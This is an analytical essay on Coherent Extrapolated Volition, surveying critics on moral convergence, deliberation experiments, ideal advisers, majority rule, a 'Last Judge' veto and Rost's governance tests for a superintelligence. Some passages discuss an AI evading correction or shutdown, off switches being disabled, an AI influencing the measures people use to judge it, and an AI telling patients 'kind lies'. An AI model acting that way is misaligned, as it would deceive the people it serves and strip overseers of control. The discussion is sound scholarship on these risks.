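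Extrapolated wishes might well agree about smacking children. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. That belief is partly about what works, so if smacking does more harm than good, most parents who do it out of concern for their children would presumably stop wanting to once they understood this. Agreement about homosexuality seems less likely. Kazeev and Phan count well over two billion adults in populations where surveys find that most people reject it. Some who reject it rely on beliefs about what God commands, which the AI could correct only if it could find out whether God commands anything. Others feel disgust and have no wish to feel otherwise.

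Yudkowsky also thinks that goodwill adds up while hatreds cancel. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the AI must decide whether to help or harm some group. Each of eight billion people adds 0.001 in favour of helping, out of general goodwill, and randomly adds or subtracts 1 because of private likes and grudges. The goodwill totals 8 million, far more than the random part, which is typically about √(8 billion), or 89,000, even though each person's private feelings are a thousand times as strong as their goodwill.

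The result depends on the grudges being independent, and real hatreds often aren't, because people learn them from their neighbours. If 50.1% of people hold the grudge and 49.9% feel the opposite, the difference is 16 million people, twice the total goodwill. People who love everyone may also disagree about what to do. A missionary who wants to save every soul and a doctor who wants to leave every patient's beliefs alone may be equally kind but would give the AI different instructions.

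Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case he says the AI must not force an answer. He would let it try more than one reasonable definition of "want", as long as it tries only a few and looks only for coherence. For example, it could extrapolate people further or apply the steps in a different order. If none of these definitions gives a coherent answer, the attempt should fail. The limit matters because an AI that tried enough definitions would probably find one under which people agreed by accident. But even a short search favours definitions that produce agreement, and a definition could easily produce it by ignoring most of what divides people. Yudkowsky wants a person to check that the answer makes sense before the AI acts on it.

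### The forager and the mathematician

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people have no fixed set of values for the AI to find. It compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill many animals and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical pattern will develop. With a different education, the same hunter-gatherer might have become a vegetarian mathematician. He would hold different values in each case, and the post denies that either set is what he "really" wants.

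One commenter replies that the two men differ less than they seem to. The mathematician probably enjoys puzzles or wants other people's respect, and the forager might want much the same things from hunting. Another points out that there may still be a fact about what a person wants even if his wishes depend on many circumstances. The AI's question is then harder, but it could look for principles that say what the person should do in each set of circumstances.

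These replies work well when circumstances change only how people pursue their aims, but they are less convincing when upbringing determines the aims themselves. A man raised to value family honour may want his daughter's obedience for its own sake, but he might have wanted her independence just as much if he had grown up elsewhere. The AI could show each of these possible fathers the other's life, but his conclusion might depend on which life he encountered first. Yudkowsky himself says that versions of Fred whose histories had diverged by chance would probably design different AIs. If possible versions of one man would disagree, agreement among billions of people must come from something that doesn't depend on such accidents of history.

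The post also raises the concern that learning may replace people's goals instead of helping them achieve them. It describes someone who tends to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. After studying game theory, he starts betraying people. His studies may have helped him get what he wanted, or they may have removed his wish to cooperate. A commenter answers that he has misunderstood the theory, because a player who cares about the other person's outcome can still reasonably cooperate. That may well be true of him, but if someone else stops caring about the other player while studying, the AI can't count that change as a gain in knowledge merely because it happened during a course.

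Another worry is that the AI's existence could change what people want. According to the post, researchers would lose much of their reason to do science if the AI could answer every scientific question on request. Several commenters reply that an AI that understood this could refuse some requests, leave some problems for people to solve, or shut down. The worry is therefore a poor reason to expect disaster, but it does make prediction harder, because the AI has to extrapolate what people would want in a world that its own presence has changed.

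### Disagreement that argument does not remove

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, go further and reject convergence as a starting assumption. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom. Replacing that axiom gives a different but equally consistent geometry, and they think people can likewise do ethics and AI safety without assuming convergence.

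In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the idea that a society has a hidden common objective that everybody's better self would endorse. They argue that people who don't share objectives can live together because they have courts, legislatures, customs and other ways to manage conflict. For example, members of opposing parties in a legislature can pass a law together if they follow its rules, even if neither side persuades the other.

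One of their examples is fairness. Some cultures think fair shares are equal, while others think they should depend on need, effort or rank. These views lead to different economies and schools, and it is hard to name a fact that would settle which is right. Leibo and colleagues add that cultures disagree about what counts as a good reason. Some communities rely on experiments, some on sacred texts and others on the judgement of elders. An AI that works out what people would believe if they "thought better" must choose a standard of good thinking, and this choice may decide some disputes before the extrapolation begins.

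They also say that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They cite research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people readily accept arguments for their own side and search for flaws in arguments for the other. This is good evidence that facts alone often fail to change minds, but weaker evidence about CEV, which is supposed to correct biased reasoning as well as ignorance. Nobody has observed people without this bias, so nobody knows how much disagreement would remain.

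CEV requires less agreement than Leibo and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a search for a single, universal human volition. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to discover. The AI can act if people's wishes overlap in a few places, and people holding any of the four views of fairness might want it to prevent a famine. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, are already widely held, although they treat these as useful human inventions rather than timeless truths. Both sides therefore accept that there is some overlap, but they disagree about whether reflection would make it much larger.

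They propose spreading decisions over many overlapping authorities and letting communities adapt AI systems to local norms. They see a fundamental danger in any one body gaining overwhelming power, so they would presumably object to a sysop whatever procedure it used. If a sysop did exist, courts and customs could manage most conflicts within its basic rules, but someone would still have to choose those rules.

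### What happens when people deliberate

Some experiments give people a little of what CEV would give them, such as balanced information and contact with people they would not normally meet. "America in One Room", held in 2019, was a long weekend of discussion. According to a panel presentation, *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, the organisers brought together a scientific sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states. The voters read briefing materials with arguments on both sides, discussed them in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed. A control group of 844 people did not attend but answered the same survey questions.

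*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' views on five major issues became much less polarised and that supporters of each party disliked the other party less. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to go home before they could apply to live and work in the country permanently. Afterwards, 40% did. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The organisers held another poll in 2023, on voting and elections, and Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant moves towards agreement between the parties.

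The effect may not last, however. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants in the first poll moderated their views in the short run, and asks readers why they "ultimately went back to their old views". Perhaps the participants forgot what they had learned, in which case their views at the end of the weekend are a better guide to what they would want if they knew more. Or perhaps they were being polite to people they had just met, and said what they really thought once home. The difference matters a great deal for CEV, because the AI has to imagine people growing up together, and its result would depend on whether it imagined them in a moderated discussion or among their usual friends.

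*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a British experiment with the "Habermas Machine", an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants in small groups wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the statements that ranked highest. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

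More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion, roughly as if a group of 100 people had moved from a 50–50 split to 54–46. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

This system resembles a small version of CEV in that it predicts how people would judge statements they have not yet read. But it predicts their reactions over minutes, not after decades of learning, and they can correct it at once. It also searches for wording that a group will accept. Two people can both endorse "the government should treat migrants fairly" while disagreeing about whom to admit, and a sysop would have to turn that sentence into a rule. An eight-point rise in agreement is useful in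 a citizens' assembly, but it suggests short discussions leave most disagreements unresolved.

Professional philosophers have had much longer than most people to think about ethics, and they still disagree. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them, mostly at universities in English-speaking countries, and let them choose more than one answer. Asked which general theory of ethics is right, 32% accepted or leaned towards *deontology*, which emphasises duties and rights, 31% towards *consequentialism*, which judges acts by their results, and 37% towards *virtue ethics*, which emphasises good character. About 48% thought it acceptable to eat meat, while about 45% favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet.

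Philosophers agreed more about some other questions. About 75% considered capital punishment impermissible and 18% permissible, while 77% said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine and 13% said they would. CEV needs agreement about what to do, so disagreement about theories matters less if the theories recommend the same acts. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of several rival theories largely agree, like climbers approaching one mountain from different sides.

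The survey is still evidence against the view that careful argument would settle most moral questions. Philosophers have heard far more arguments about ethics than most people, and they have not converged on a theory. It is also hard to tell whether expertise changes their minds. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but this may be because believers are more likely to study religion. Philosophers also have ordinary human brains, careers that reward new objections, and backgrounds much less varied than humanity's. The people imagined in CEV have considered many arguments too, but they are also more intelligent and have fewer of the impulses they dislike.

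The evidence suggests that better information and better company can quickly reduce some disagreements, and that many people share a few strong judgements about particular cases. But nobody has tested anything like the changes CEV would make, and the extrapolation could plausibly reveal disagreements that people now know too little to have.

### Railton's informed adviser

Even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, there would still be a question about why Fred should accept what his wiser version wants. Philosophers discussed a similar question long before CEV, because some of them hold *ideal-advisor theories*, which define what is good for a person in terms of what that person would want if fully informed.

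In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country. He craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. But he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and situation and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

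Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself. An adviser who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but he would still want Lonnie to buy one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that people who knew the plot of a film would no longer want to watch it. A commenter on the post makes the same distinction in reply, saying that the AI should ask the wiser version what the present person should do, and that you can recommend a film to a friend without wanting to see it again.

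Lonnie's case is almost as easy as Fred's choice between two boxes, because Lonnie knows he wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. Ideal-advisor theories have more trouble when someone has to choose between whole ways of life.

### Lives that nobody can compare

To advise Ann on whether to live as a farmer, a soldier or a nun, her adviser needs to know what each life would be like. David Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that descriptions are not enough, because some experiences are very different from any description of them. The adviser would have to live these lives, at least in imagination. But it may be impossible to keep the experience of one life intact while gaining the experience of another. Someone raised in an Amish community who knows little of the outside world experiences life there differently from someone who has spent years in New York. To have the first person's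 experience, the adviser would have to forget New York, but would then be unable to compare the two lives.

Sobel considered an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and remembers them all at the end. This lets her have each experience without interference from the others. But once she remembers them all, she has to judge a life of contented ignorance when she is no longer ignorant. Her memories might also affect her in ways unrelated to the value of the lives. For example, she might find all of them tedious after living a thousand.

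Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people experience lives through their own personalities. Suppose Ann is shy and the adviser is considering whether Ann should become a comedian. If the adviser stays shy, she will find every performance frightening and may never learn why comedians love their work. If she becomes outgoing, she may love it too, but she must then return to some particular personality to compare that life with others. A shy judge and an outgoing judge could rank the lives differently even with the same information.

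Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson took up these objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), where "personal CEV" means extrapolating one person's wishes. They suggest, drawing on Bostrom's parliamentary model, that the AI could imagine many versions of Ann, each with the knowledge and experience that one mind can hold, and have them bargain over what she should do. Unlike a single adviser who has lived every life, none of these versions would need to combine incompatible experiences.

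This solves the problem of fitting every life into one mind, but it creates a social choice problem among the versions of Ann. Each version may prefer the life she has got used to, much as Elster's fox adjusted to doing without grapes. The AI must decide how many versions of each kind to include. If it imagines 20 farmers and one nun, farming will probably have an advantage because there are more farmers, whether or not it is the better life for Ann. The parliament also needs a way to compare how strongly its members feel. These problems are less serious when nearly every version gives the same advice, such as not to take up smoking.

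Muehlhauser and Williamson also pointed out that CEV is a method for finding out what to do, while ideal-advisor theories are meant to define what is good. A single clear case with the wrong answer is enough to refute a definition, but a method can still be worth using despite some errors if the alternatives make more. This is a fair defence against the more exotic counterexamples. It is weaker if the errors concern basic rules for everyone, and CEV's supporters still need some other way to tell whether the method is accurate.

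### Advice from a stranger

An adviser can know Ann's life perfectly and still not care about it as she does. Sobel suggested that someone used to a far richer mental life might see an ordinary human life as we might see life after severe brain damage. Such an adviser might even want the ordinary Ann to die. Margo's earlier self, who dreaded dementia, seems to have felt something similar about the life Margo later enjoyed. This advice would be less likely to win in a parliament that included only slightly improved versions of Ann, but its members would also know less.

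Rosati's deeper objection is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person is able to care about. If learning everything would change Ann's character, she may reasonably ask why the resulting woman's opinions should matter to her, even though that woman began as Ann. Similarly, a religious child who will grow up to reject religion has no obvious reason to treat the adult's opinion as her own deeper wish.

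One reply is that Ann might approve of each change as it happened. She decides to read a book, the woman who has read it decides to visit another country, and so on. If nobody forces or deceives her, the final opinion seems to be hers in the same way that people's present opinions are theirs. But if each step kept 99.9% of what she cares about, only about 37% would remain after 1,000 steps. Ann might agree to every step, yet refuse to start if somebody first showed her the final result. Her approval of each step is better evidence that the final opinion is hers when she can also remember why she cared about her old aims and explain why she gave them up.

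Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this worry. He would act on wishes that people could come to understand through long education. He would be reluctant to hand the world over to wishes that people today could not understand at all, unless there were an understandable reason, because "otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care." This limit keeps the adviser from becoming entirely alien, but it doesn't guarantee that people would approve of what they came to understand, since someone can follow an argument and still hate its conclusion.

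He also denies that humanity's CEV has any moral authority, and says he has no duty to change his mind if it does something he disagrees with. But in the same essay he writes that when he asks what he should care about, all he can do is take the answer he would give with more knowledge and reflection and call it right. The two claims are compatible if the first is about the AI's answer for humanity and the second is about his own extrapolated answer. The AI would choose something acceptable across a range of predicted wishes, which may not be the best decision of any one person. That makes CEV a possible way to govern people who disagree, but it gives each of them less reason to regard the result as what they really wanted.

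### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* raises a different problem for anyone who says that things are valuable because people want them. People usually trust an observer in good conditions because those conditions help the observer detect something that is there anyway. A working watch, for example, is a better guide than a broken one because it more reliably tracks the time, which does not depend on either watch. If some lives are better than others whatever anybody wants, an informed person might likewise be better at recognising them. But if people's wants *make* lives good, the informed person has nothing further to detect, and it is unclear why the wants Ann would have if she were better informed should count for more than the ones she has.

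Philosophers could defend idealising by saying it gives more plausible answers, such as clear fluids for Lonnie. Enoch considers this ad hoc because it repairs the theory's results without explaining why wants should have to pass a test. Sobel had criticised full-information theories but defended idealisation in a later reply. On his view, a person who wants something cares about the thing itself, not a mistaken picture of it. Learning what the option is like lets her respond to what she would actually get. Someone who values Ann's wants can therefore value her informed wants for the same reason.

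Sobel's reply explains why the AI should correct Fred's belief about the boxes, but it explains less well why the AI should weaken his hatred of Steve. Fred may understand exactly what killing Steve would involve and still want to do it. Yudkowsky relies here on another of Fred's desires, his wish to be free of hatred, but he then needs a reason to favour that wish over the hatred. If Fred identifies with the wish and regards the hatred as something that happens to him, that seems a good reason. But when someone feels torn, like a monk who sometimes wants to leave his monastery and sometimes despises this desire, extrapolating his wishes may require choosing a side when he hasn't.

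CEV's supporters can hold that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, and that informed people are more likely to recognize them. This would answer Enoch's question and give some reason to expect agreement, but supporters would then have to explain what these independent values are and why people would come to recognize them after learning more. Or they can defend CEV as a fair procedure and make no claim about value. They would still have to explain why following people's imagined wishes is fairer than following their actual ones when the two conflict.

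### Ideals without a common endpoint

Two papers from 2026 keep the idea that AI should help people become more than they are now, but give up parts of CEV. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to build AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They contrast this with CEV and don't assume flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. They allow for several good ways to live and want people and communities to be able to choose among them.

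They distinguish "consented guidance" from imposition. A woman who wants to learn to concentrate may ask an AI to keep reminding her when she would rather be scrolling through videos. The AI holds her to an aim she chose, as a doctor or lawyer might. If a company decides that she ought to concentrate more and steers her without telling her, it imposes its own idea of a good life. Consented guidance largely avoids the stranger's authority, because Ann sets the ideal herself and can switch to an AI that simply follows instructions. But the AI then can't steer her away from an ideal she would reject if she knew more. Consent is also much harder to arrange for a sysop's common rules, since people can't each choose a different answer to the question of who owns Jerusalem.

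Kazeev and Phan are more willing to override what people want, arguing that people's everyday choices often undermine the society they say they hope for. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. Kazeev and Phan see using *wasta* as a reasonable response to bad institutions, but they don't want AI to help preserve those institutions. This sounds much like Yudkowsky, but they criticize CEV as "volitional all the way down" because it still makes correctness depend on what people would want, which nobody can know without carrying out the whole extrapolation.

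They propose a fixed floor instead. The AI should aim to be competent at solving the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that people who disagree about how to live can still accept these qualities, because they help with almost any goal. They also argue that developers can test for them without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by checking whether an AI's forecasts come true. Above the floor, the AI should adapt to different cultures on matters such as whether grown children should live near their parents.

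The floor and CEV can lead to different actions. Suppose a doctor's AI finds that patients take their medicine more reliably if it exaggerates the chance of a cure. If humanity's extrapolated wishes approved of kind lies, an AI following CEV would tell them. Under Kazeev and Phan's rule, the AI could choose its words gently but could not say anything it believed to be false. They accept that honesty may not serve every goal, so this part of the floor is a commitment that does not follow from usefulness alone.

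Kazeev and Phan's floor is easier to check than anybody's extrapolated volition, and it needs much less agreement. But tools that help with almost any goal also help with bad ones. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everyone, and they acknowledge that such rules can still be unjust. A sysop could announce its rules honestly, apply them equally to every domain, and still let parents beat their children.

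## Majority power, fixed rights and which choices can be undone

If a sysop's rules let parents beat their children, people need some way to change those rules. But a procedure that lets a majority remove a bad rule may also let it remove a good one. Yudkowsky faced this problem when deciding whether the AI should start by acting on humanity's combined extrapolated wishes or by serving each person's wishes separately. He chose the combined wishes, mainly because he thought people could later undo that choice but not the other.

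### A hatch that opens one way

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that gives each person their own wish might be the best final arrangement. He objects only to starting with it, and his main argument has three premises:

1. A collective procedure can adopt an individual one. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favour separate domains, the AI will set them up.
2. An individual procedure can't adopt a collective one. Each person's wishes govern only that person's affairs, so nobody's wishes can change the rules between people.
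3. Nobody yet knows which kind of procedure is right.

He concludes that the AI should start with the collective procedure. If programmers started with the individual procedure, they would have to write permanent rules between people and get them exactly right on the first attempt. The argument doesn't assume that majorities are wise. He told a correspondent that he would start with the individual procedure if people could move only from an individual procedure to a collective one.

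Under the first premise, a collective procedure can adopt separate domains, but a majority that enjoys its power may never do so, and it may also make its power permanent. Yudkowsky himself guesses that humanity might start by imposing a bill of rights on every later system, even if people change their minds. That bill might be excellent, but a majority able to fix everyone's rights permanently can also make its own privileges permanent. Some harms would also outlast any reform. If a majority had dissenters' minds altered, a later vote could give them domains but might not restore their former selves.

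The second premise depends on the details of the individual procedure. People with separate domains could agree to pool them, but they couldn't bind anyone who refused, so a single refusal would block any new common rule that needs everyone's consent. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be only e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. Designers could avoid this by adding an amendment rule that lets 90% of people change the rules between domains by voting for the change twice, 50 years apart. Such a scheme is already partly collective, as Yudkowsky could point out, because 90% of people can bind the rest. But designers then have a range of schemes to choose from, and the one-way argument counts only against the extreme ones that nobody can amend.

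The third premise, uncertainty, can support either side. Yudkowsky used to be a strict libertarian who would have ruled out even the smallest contact without consent, but he became less sure as he learned more. However, a surgeon who isn't sure whether an unconscious patient agreed to an optional operation shouldn't operate. Someone who doubts that majorities may coerce people could likewise conclude that the AI shouldn't give majorities that power. Yudkowsky's best answer is that leaving people alone can also do permanent harm, as when an AI helps an infant become something other than a human adult.

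What remains of the argument is a comparison of risks. Let *p* be the probability that an individual scheme is right, *s* the probability that a collective procedure would then adopt it, and *t* the probability that an individual scheme would become collective if that were right. Ignoring mistaken changes, the risk of getting stuck with the wrong arrangement is

*p*(1 − *s*) after a collective start, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) after an individual start.

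Yudkowsky's version assumes that *s* is close to 1 and *t* is 0. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.3, the collective start has a 20% risk of a permanent hostile majority, and the individual start has a 35% risk of permanently wrong domains, so the collective start is still safer. But if a permanent hostile majority is twice as bad as permanently wrong domains, the individual start is slightly better. The argument gives designers a good reason to choose a procedure that people can leave, but it doesn't show that people can leave majority rule.

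### The other 80%

Yudkowsky gives an example of a majority that people might be unable to escape. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% are selfish, so they wouldn't vote for anything that hurts themselves. They might still vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them, since none of the voters would be among the victims. The 80% might then take away the 20%'s say, or make sure the 20% also grew up selfish, so that nobody with a vote would be left to object.

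Selfish people would have some reason not to take this second step. Once 80% have excluded the other 20%, 80% of those who remain can do the same, and after four rounds only 41% of humanity would still have a say. Anyone who fears ending up in a later minority should want a rule that protects everyone's vote. This incentive disappears if the 80% are so alike that they never expect to split, and it doesn't protect the beings they create, who never had votes.

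A smaller and less determined majority could be just as dangerous. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that under many voting rules, a bloc of 51% that agrees on everything could have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if it cared only slightly about doing so. In ordinary politics, persecuting half the population risks civil war, so a majority with a mild wish to do it usually gives up the idea. A sysop would remove that deterrent. Yudkowsky's coherence rules, which let a strongly opposed minority block a half-hearted majority, would help here, but he no longer wanted to build them into the starting procedure.

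Adding up how strongly people feel can produce the opposite problem. Cederborg considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose Bob values exactly one of *n* options at 1 and all the others at 0. His variance is then about 1/*n*, and rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about √*n*. Someone who values half the options at 1 and half at 0 gets a gap of only 2. If the AI considers 10²⁴ possible futures, Bob's gap is 10¹², while eight billion people with gaps of 2 have a combined gap of 1.6 × 10¹⁰, so Bob gets his way even if all of them oppose him.

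Yudkowsky calls the 80/20 case "a real possibility" but refuses to change the procedure to prevent it. He worries in general about complexity and error, and he fears that an added rule may forbid something that makes more sense than the programmers realise. He also thinks programmers who interfered would be ashamed if humanity turned out to be kinder than they had feared. These are good reasons against elaborate rules, but they are weaker against a short rule that nobody may torture anyone, because it is hard to imagine what valuable future that rule would prevent.

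### Rovner and the 5%

In Yudkowsky's second case, the minority may have a complaint even if the majority is right. He imagines letting the majority decide, which gives up his one chance to free humanity, and then discovering that he belongs to the 5% of people whose considered view is pure libertarianism. He accepts that risk and adds that this outcome would be better than being dead.

If these libertarians only want to be left alone, the majority could give them domains and lose little by it. They might instead want nobody anywhere to interfere with anyone else, and then the other 95% would have to give up every common rule that some person rejects. Even the more modest request is hard to grant. A rule letting people do as they like with their own computers would protect the 5%, but the selfish 80% wanted the same rule, and it would leave any being inside those computers without protection.

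Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that both cases made him uncomfortable, though he couldn't say why. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner considered some things wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, while CEV puts them to a vote. But an AI has no list of inalienable rights to consult and can learn about them only from people who believe in them. If most extrapolated people don't share the belief, the majority may win. Yudkowsky then asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that it should have power only over that minority, and Yudkowsky replied that this would already build an individual procedure into the AI. When Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky urged him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

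The point about where the AI would find these rights is less decisive than it sounds, because someone who believes in rights can agree that the AI must learn about them from people and still deny that a majority settles what they are. An AI might learn arithmetic from books that people wrote, but no vote can change what 7 × 8 is. The designers would still have to decide which people to believe, and this is the stronger part of Yudkowsky's case. He won't write his own list of rights into an AI because he wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to do the same with theirs.

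In his last reply, he treats two kinds of imposition as equal when they aren't. If the AI protects the 5%, the majority loses some power over them, but if it doesn't, the 5% lose power over their own lives. Most people would consider the second loss worse, at least when the dispute concerns only the adults who want to be left alone. When it also concerns their children, the majority has a stronger claim to intervene.

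Yudkowsky also says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be under 3%, while the chance for a list of two would be 49%. His doubts are therefore a much stronger objection to a long bill of rights than to a short one.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky would let the programmers veto the outcome but not steer it. Before the AI starts acting, they may appoint a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted result and can only approve or reject it. The programmers may also abandon the project at any time before the AI starts.

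The judge's power to refuse differs from a bill of rights in two main ways. The judge sees the actual proposal, whereas the drafters of a bill must decide what to forbid before they know what humanity would choose. A bill also makes people live with its drafters' choice, while a refusal, Yudkowsky says, leaves humanity no worse off than before. His claim holds only if waiting is safe. A refusal would do great harm if a rival were about to launch a more dangerous AI, or if millions of people were dying of diseases that the AI would cure.

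The judge's task is hard because a good future would also look shocking. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be pleased that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. Likewise, a judge might see parents weeping because the AI had let their infants go their own way. After reading subtle philosophical arguments for allowing this, the judge would have to decide whether it was a moral disaster or progress. Yudkowsky doubts he could answer ten such questions without a mistake.

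He says that choosing whether to peek at the result is far from trivial. Arbital illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out CEV. If they look at the result, they may reject it because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they don't look, an unnoticed error may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the result. The judge would still see a predicted future, which might contain material that could manipulate a human mind.

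An off switch can also steer without anyone pressing it. American presidents influence laws by threatening to veto them, and extrapolated people who expected a veto might change their wishes to avoid it. Arbital would have the AI delete this worry from the people it models. It then proposes a longer procedure for dealing with a selfish majority:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, and the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project approve or reject the result.
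2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person that, given unchecked power, would act alone without caring about others.
3. The contributors approve or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

If the AI leaves out people's selfish parts, they can hardly complain that this is one-sided, because acting on those parts would have meant treating everyone else the same way. This is a good answer to someone who would enslave others. It is less fair to someone who cares about other people but thinks it disrespectful to act on their imagined wishes, and who might fail a test of whether she would extrapolate them. The procedure also gives the contributors two vetoes that nobody else has, weighted by how much they contributed.

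In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that an off switch does not make a dangerous goal safe. The switch may malfunction, or reckless people may remove it. Sensible people might disable it after several refusals because they suspect a fault and fear that a rival will launch something worse. Extrapolating the judge may not help either, because the result could be a mind that understands the danger but feels it has no right to overrule humans. Cederborg compares the switch to a seat belt, which makes a driver safer unless he thinks it protects him from everything.

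### How much three attempts can choose

Yudkowsky's limit of three attempts works well against anyone hoping for an unusual result. If each design has an independent 10% chance of producing a feature the programmer wants, three attempts give a 27% chance of getting it at least once, while sixteen, the number he warns against, give 81%. If the chance per design is only one in a thousand, three attempts give a 0.3% chance.

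The limit works less well when a question could easily go either way. Suppose each design has an even chance of giving chimpanzees a say. A programmer who can see the results and rejects every design that doesn't has an 87.5% chance of getting one that does within three attempts, which is a great deal of control over one question. If the programmers learn only whether the Last Judge approved, this influence passes to the judge, who could reject acceptable futures in the hope of a better one. The judge therefore has to decide only whether an outcome is tolerable, even if a better one might be available.

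Yudkowsky's examples of second attempts aren't neutral either. He would let the programmers extrapolate an idealised generic human with "an initial push toward altruism", or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He refuses to favour compassion in the first attempt because that would decide the outcome for humanity. If the second attempt favours it, the programmers are still deciding the outcome, though with better evidence that they need to.

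### Rule by a mind nobody can check

Even if a sysop passes every test its builders give it, the people under it may ask what gives it the right to rule them. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle's scheme, in which rule by one is monarchy when it serves the common good and tyranny when it serves the ruler. On this view, a single AI that served humanity would be a philosopher-king. But knowing best what others should do does not by itself give anyone the right to command them.

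Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has much less power than a sysop. It has one defined job, such as checking that countries keep their treaties, and existing governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve the AI, and they must periodically renew its authority. Rost assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, and compares it with human institutions on six tests.

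| Test | Human comparison | Problem with the AI | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A sentencing algorithm | Citizens can't assess its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its work | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It must accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Freedom from domination | The European Commission | Citizens can't effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
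| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success invites wider powers | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

The legitimacy test draws on John Rawls's principle that governments must be able to justify their basic rules with reasons all citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways of failing it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges use a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. The maker could have fixed this by publishing the method. Publication wouldn't help if a superintelligence reasoned in ways that no human could follow.

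People follow advice they can't check. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and that they can judge this from its record, as patients judge a doctor. Rost considers this the most promising defence of rule by AI. But a superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it.

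The safeguards would also tend to fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. If three independent checks each miss 10% of serious faults, together they miss only 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same people's ability to understand the institution, they may miss the same 10%. Rost argues that this happens when the gap in ability between rulers and ruled becomes too large.

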